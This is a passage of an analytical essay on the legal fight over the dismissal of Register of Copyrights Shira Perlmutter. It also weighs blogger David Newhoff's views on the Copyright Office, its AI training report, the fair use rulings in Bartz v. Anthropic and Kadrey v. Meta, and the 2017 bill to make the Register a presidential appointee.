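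The Court decided both cases on June 29, 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law allowed the President to remove only for specified causes. The Court held this protection unconstitutional because principal officers who exercise executive power must remain accountable to the President. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept a similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Reserve's unique role and the long tradition of independent central banks. The next day, it refused to suspend Perlmutter's injunction and said this was "not a ruling on the merits," as IPWatchdog reported.

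*Slaughter* and *Cook* don't fit Perlmutter's case well. Both were about whether Congress may limit a president's reasons for dismissing someone. Congress has set no such limit for the Librarian or the Register, and the dispute is over who may dismiss the Register.

In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, the law professor Blake Reid (2026) thinks *Slaughter* weakens Pan's argument that the Register has little executive power. The Court counted rulemaking and in-house adjudication as executive work, and the Copyright Office does both. But Reid thinks Perlmutter's strongest argument rests on the vacancies act, whose scope *Slaughter* doesn't settle. He adds that the Constitution expressly permits Congress to let department heads appoint lesser officers, so the government would have to extend *Slaughter* considerably to win on its fallback argument.

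*Cook* helps Perlmutter less than it might seem to. She relied on it in her August 31 appeal brief, according to *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing* (Robertson, 2026). The obvious comparison is between the Federal Reserve's traditional independence and the Library's long association with Congress. But Reid argues that presidents mostly left the Library alone out of political restraint, not because the law required it, and the removals by Jackson and Lincoln fit his view.

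Two Democrats in Congress, Morelle and Raskin (2026), make a more promising argument for Perlmutter in their appeal brief, *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the legal group that filed the brief, they argue that *Slaughter* concerned powerful agency heads whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and gives him no new power over a lesser officer whom somebody else appoints.

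The "unicorn" problem also came up at the Supreme Court, when Chief Justice John Roberts, Justice Sonia Sotomayor and the government's lawyer briefly discussed Perlmutter's case during the argument in *Slaughter*. Sotomayor described a choice between taking away an office's executive functions and taking away the President's power to remove its head. Reid thinks the conservative justices would have disliked both options. Stripping the Copyright Office of its executive work could wreck the registration system, while denying the President the power to remove the Register would create an exception to *Slaughter* that other agencies could try to claim. He guesses that the justices preferred to wait and hope that Congress or the President would make the case unnecessary. His guess would explain why the Court refused the government's request and gave no view of the law.

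### The case in December 2026

In July 2026, Kelly asked both sides how *Slaughter* and *Cook* affected the case, and they filed their answers on July 31. Perlmutter also asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn Kelly's denial of a preliminary injunction, which the administration opposed in a filing that Law360 reported on October 2. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have issued a final ruling, and the September 2025 injunction still protects her.

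Blanche's claim to be acting Librarian has had little practical effect in Congress. Newlen, not Blanche, presented the Library's budget request to a Senate subcommittee on May 12, 2026. In *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, Newlen (2026) used the title "Acting Librarian of Congress" and called the Library "a legislative branch agency." The hearing didn't settle who lawfully holds the post, but it shows that the senators were willing to treat Newlen as its holder.

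Newhoff does not seem to have returned to the lawsuit. In April 2026 The Illusion of More still had only the May and June posts under Perlmutter's name. His legal judgments have held up well so far. Pan, like Newhoff, saw the dispute as one about the appointment of an acting Librarian, and two appeals judges found the dismissal probably unlawful. His cautious "doesn't necessarily have the authority" also remains right, since no court has finally decided the point. His reason in May, that Library staff work for the legislature, is more doubtful. One could always object that much of the Register's work is executive, and *Slaughter* has strengthened that objection.

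Newhoff did not discuss how little a victory might protect Perlmutter. The President can nominate a new Librarian at any time. If the Senate confirms the nominee, the new Librarian can dismiss her on the first day, and her argument about Blanche will be no defense.

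## What Newhoff thought the dismissal would damage

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to "promote the progress of science and useful arts" by granting authors and inventors exclusive rights for a limited time. In the May post, Newhoff wrote that people should see the two dismissals as an attack on that purpose. He argued that authoritarian governments always try to weaken the professions that copyright supports while destroying evidence of history and science. His example of the talent the country was losing was the scholar Alondra Nelson, who had just resigned from bodies advising the National Science Foundation and the Library of Congress.

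Authors kept the same exclusive rights after the dismissal, though, and courts still decided which uses were fair. Any harm to the constitutional purpose would have to be indirect, through a loss of expertise or worse advice from the government. Nelson's resignation is weak evidence of lost expertise, since she described a gradual decline at the science board that had little to do with copyright.

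Newhoff also feared for creators if the administration let AI developers build whatever they wanted "without oversight of any kind." But the Copyright Office can't stop a company from training a model, and Lowenstein Sandler points out that even a final version of the training report wouldn't regulate developers. A more pliable Register could do damage by rewriting the advice that judges and members of Congress read. Newhoff soon wrote about a more direct threat to oversight, a House Republican proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In *Is Congress Prepared to Scuttle Good State Laws for AI Developers*, he warned that the ban would almost certainly defeat a California bill requiring developers to tell copyright owners, on request, whether their registered works had been used for training.

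Newhoff's concern for the Office as a neutral adviser predated the dismissal. In 2020 a senator asked the Office about the Internet Archive, which had lifted its waiting lists during the pandemic and was lending about 1.4 million digitized books without limit. The Office answered that fair use probably didn't cover this, but declined to prejudge any lawsuit. On The Illusion of More, Newhoff praised the Office for "doing exactly what it's supposed to do." He agreed with its answer, so the praise was easy to give. But he had also criticized its guidance on registering works that contain AI material, which he thought would confuse applicants and overburden examiners, without accusing the Office of bad faith.

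In the June post, Newhoff added that the dismissal would harm Congress. The Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library, writes confidential reports for members of both parties, and Newhoff thought nobody in Congress wanted the White House directing it. A bill the House passed in June 2026 partly supports his view. Under the bill, congressional leaders would appoint the Librarian, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026). House members moved to protect their research service, but they were willing to give up control of the Copyright Office by letting the President choose the Register.

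### "I wouldn't panic just yet"

Newhoff ended his discussion of motive in the May post by saying the country was in "a lot of uncertainty pending chaos." On May 23, Digital Music News reported that the chaos was already "total." By June, Newhoff disagreed, calling such talk "premature and self-defeating for creators."

He didn't explain why it was self-defeating. One likely reason is that American copyright owners must register a work before suing over it in federal court, so anyone who gave up on the Office would weaken their own position. His one fact in support of calm was that the Office was still processing registration applications, but he gave no figures and didn't say whether it was issuing certificates at the usual rate. He also thought it "safe to assume" that the Office had paused some of its advisory work, including a fourth report on AI.

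The Office kept working. The judge who refused to reinstate Perlmutter in July 2025 was not persuaded that it would stop functioning without her, and in 2026 it finished digitizing more than 25,000 historical record books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *NewsNet Issue 1099*. This recordkeeping work is weak evidence of how quickly an author could get a certificate in May 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with total chaos.

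The advisory work also resumed, at least in part. By May 2026 Perlmutter, still in office under the appeals court's injunction, was answering questions at a Senate oversight hearing where senators defended the Office's independence, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence* (2026). She said it was time for Congress to consider making permanent some exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks, including one for repairing farm machinery. She also said Congress might need to respond to *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed liability for contributing to other people's infringement. Both points appear in a summary for research libraries, *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

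The AI study, however, remained incomplete. In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office promised the final training report "in the near future," but in August 2026 its *Artificial Intelligence Study* page gave the date only as "in the future" and listed no fourth part. The gap is substantial because the Office had put off some of the hardest questions to a later part, including who is liable when a model's output infringes and whether developers break the law by stripping authors' names and titles from the works they copy.

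Newhoff answered the first question in his comments to the Office, published on The Illusion of More. He argued that a developer could be directly liable for copying a work into its training data, and secondarily liable for failing to prevent its system from producing an infringing copy. He was probably right that the fourth report had stalled. The cause is unclear, but it could be the lawsuit, caution on Perlmutter's part or ordinary delay. Meanwhile, the disputes have multiplied. Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

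### Newhoff and the Office on fair use

Newhoff thanked Perlmutter for getting the training report out, but he judged developers much more harshly than her Office did on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying. The Office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative." It compared copies of *The Big Sleep* in various languages with a model that can correct grammar or translate emails, and found it hard not to see a transformation.

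Newhoff disagreed in The Illusion of More's *Finding Fair Use for GAI Training is Highly Problematic*. He found it difficult to see how any court could treat building a "creator robot" as a transformative purpose. He argued that in the cases developers like to cite, the copying had produced something different in kind. Google's book scanning gave readers information about the books, and its copying of Oracle's code helped programs work together. He sees the main purpose of generative AI as producing "authorship" without authors.

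Newhoff came close to making one exception, for his friend David Bolinsky, a medical animator. Bolinsky had used AI to make about a hundred ten-second animations for a scientific conference in weeks, when the work would otherwise have taken well over a year. Newhoff conceded that a tool used this way arguably promotes authorship. But the same tool would also reach a hundred million unskilled users, and nobody could yet tell whether they would mostly use it for good or for scams and pornography. He thought this uncertainty should itself count against the developers, since the purposes of video recorders and Google Books had not changed materially in the years after their court cases.

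That last argument would make fair use nearly impossible for any general-purpose technology that reaches court early. The Office more workably treated transformation as a matter of degree and looked at what a particular model is for. If a developer trains an audio model on recordings to generate new recordings, the use is "at best, modestly transformative." Using the same model to remove distortion from recordings is more transformative. Effective restrictions on output can also help the developer's fair use case.

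The report was still valuable to Newhoff because it undercut the developers' case for blanket permission. The Office rejected the argument that training makes no use of a work's expression and is therefore inherently transformative. It reasoned that language models absorb how writers select and arrange words, which is the essence of expression. It also found the comparison between AI training and human learning faulty. Newhoff had already written that anyone who made that comparison about art should go to "the break-out session on sci-fi." If judges accept the Office's view, developers will have to defend each use on its facts.

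The Office went further than Newhoff on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Newhoff wrote that new AI music in Alex Warren's style doesn't directly reduce the value of Warren's song "Ordinary," even if such music could eventually make Warren unnecessary. He thought copyright law didn't clearly prevent this, while the Office was willing to count such harm as market dilution. Newhoff had more confidence in the argument that developers harm copyright owners by failing to pay for licenses.

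Critics of the report have focused on dilution. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* called it a "fringe theory" that too much creative work is bad, and quoted the Office's admission that it was in "uncharted territory." Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, is a longtime opponent of Newhoff's, but his "Ordinary" example has much the same problem, since the statute concerns the market for the work that was copied. A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, also disputes the first-factor analysis. It argues that letting people generate new, non-infringing works makes the training more transformative, which is nearly the opposite of Newhoff's position.

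### The training report in court

Within seven weeks of the report's release, two federal trial judges in Northern California found that training AI on books was transformative. Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Chhabria ruled two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both rulings fit the Office's view that training is "often" transformative and go against Newhoff's reading of the first fair use factor.

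Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much of the rest. Alsup held that Anthropic's use of pirated books was infringing, which led to one of the largest settlements in American copyright history, as *Training on Trial* (2026) recounts. Chhabria did not think an unlawful source decided the matter, but he took market dilution seriously, which Alsup did not. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence. They would have survived summary judgment with "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all," as quoted in Mondaq's *From Input to Impact*.

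The agreement between Chhabria's ruling and the Copyright Office's report is poor evidence that the Office persuaded him. He had pressed Meta's lawyers on the same worry on May 1, before the report came out, and Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) notes how closely the decision followed his comments around that hearing.

IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* oversimplified in February 2026 when it said, by contrast, that courts were increasingly "taking a different direction" from the report. Its first example is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a decision that came before the report. The court rejected fair use for a company that had used Westlaw's legal material to build a competing product, which fits the Office's concern about competition fairly well.

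It is hard to tell how much the report has influenced judges. In July 2026 Lowenstein Sandler still described its persuasive weight mostly as something a final version could have, perhaps in appeals by copyright owners trying to overturn the California rulings. If a final version would have that weight, the delay in publishing it has hurt creators somewhat, even though Perlmutter is still in her job.

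### Pallante and the 2017 bill

In his footnote about Hayden, Newhoff called her removal of Pallante an "improper and sudden ouster" that had "nothing to do with these recent events." In October 2016, weeks after taking office, Hayden made Pallante a senior adviser for digital strategy and named an acting Register, according to the Library of Congress' *Librarian of Congress Makes Senior-Level Appointments* (2016). Fortune (2016) described the move as a demotion that led Pallante to resign. Rumors spread that Google was behind it. Fortune's source said instead that the two women had clashed and that Pallante had said the Register was not subordinate to the Librarian.

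Newhoff is right to distinguish the two cases legally. Hayden was a confirmed Librarian with the power to choose her own Register, a power Perlmutter says Trump and Blanche lacked. He mainly objected to how Hayden used that power. He returned to this complaint in 2019, in The Illusion of More's *Announced Departure of Register Temple Provokes Tired Anti-Copyright Rhetoric*, where he urged her to respect Congress and the Office's history when she picked the next Register.

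His alarm in 2025 is harder to reconcile with his support for H.R. 1695, a 2017 bill that would have let the President appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Newhoff supported it because the Library and the Copyright Office do different work and need different expertise, and he pointed out that Congress had been discussing the change since before Hayden's nomination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the Register would answer only to the President and special interests. Newhoff thought the group was exploiting contempt for Trump, and wrote on The Illusion of More that the change would remain "sound policy no matter who occupies the White House." The House passed the bill 378 to 48, but it stalled when a Senate committee claimed jurisdiction and saw no need to act immediately, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*.

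One can consistently want Congress to give the President this power and object when he takes it without Congress's approval. Senate confirmation would also have been a check on his choice of Register, and Perkins never faced it. But confirmation doesn't protect someone already in the job. Had the bill become law, Trump could very probably have dismissed the Register over an unwelcome report, with the same harm to nonpartisan advice. Perlmutter's argument that only a Librarian can remove her would not have helped her.

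Newhoff doesn't mention the 2017 bill in either of his posts about Perlmutter, and he doesn't seem to have written about the similar bill the House passed in 2026. EFF opposed both bills, arguing each time that a presidential appointment would make the Office much more political.
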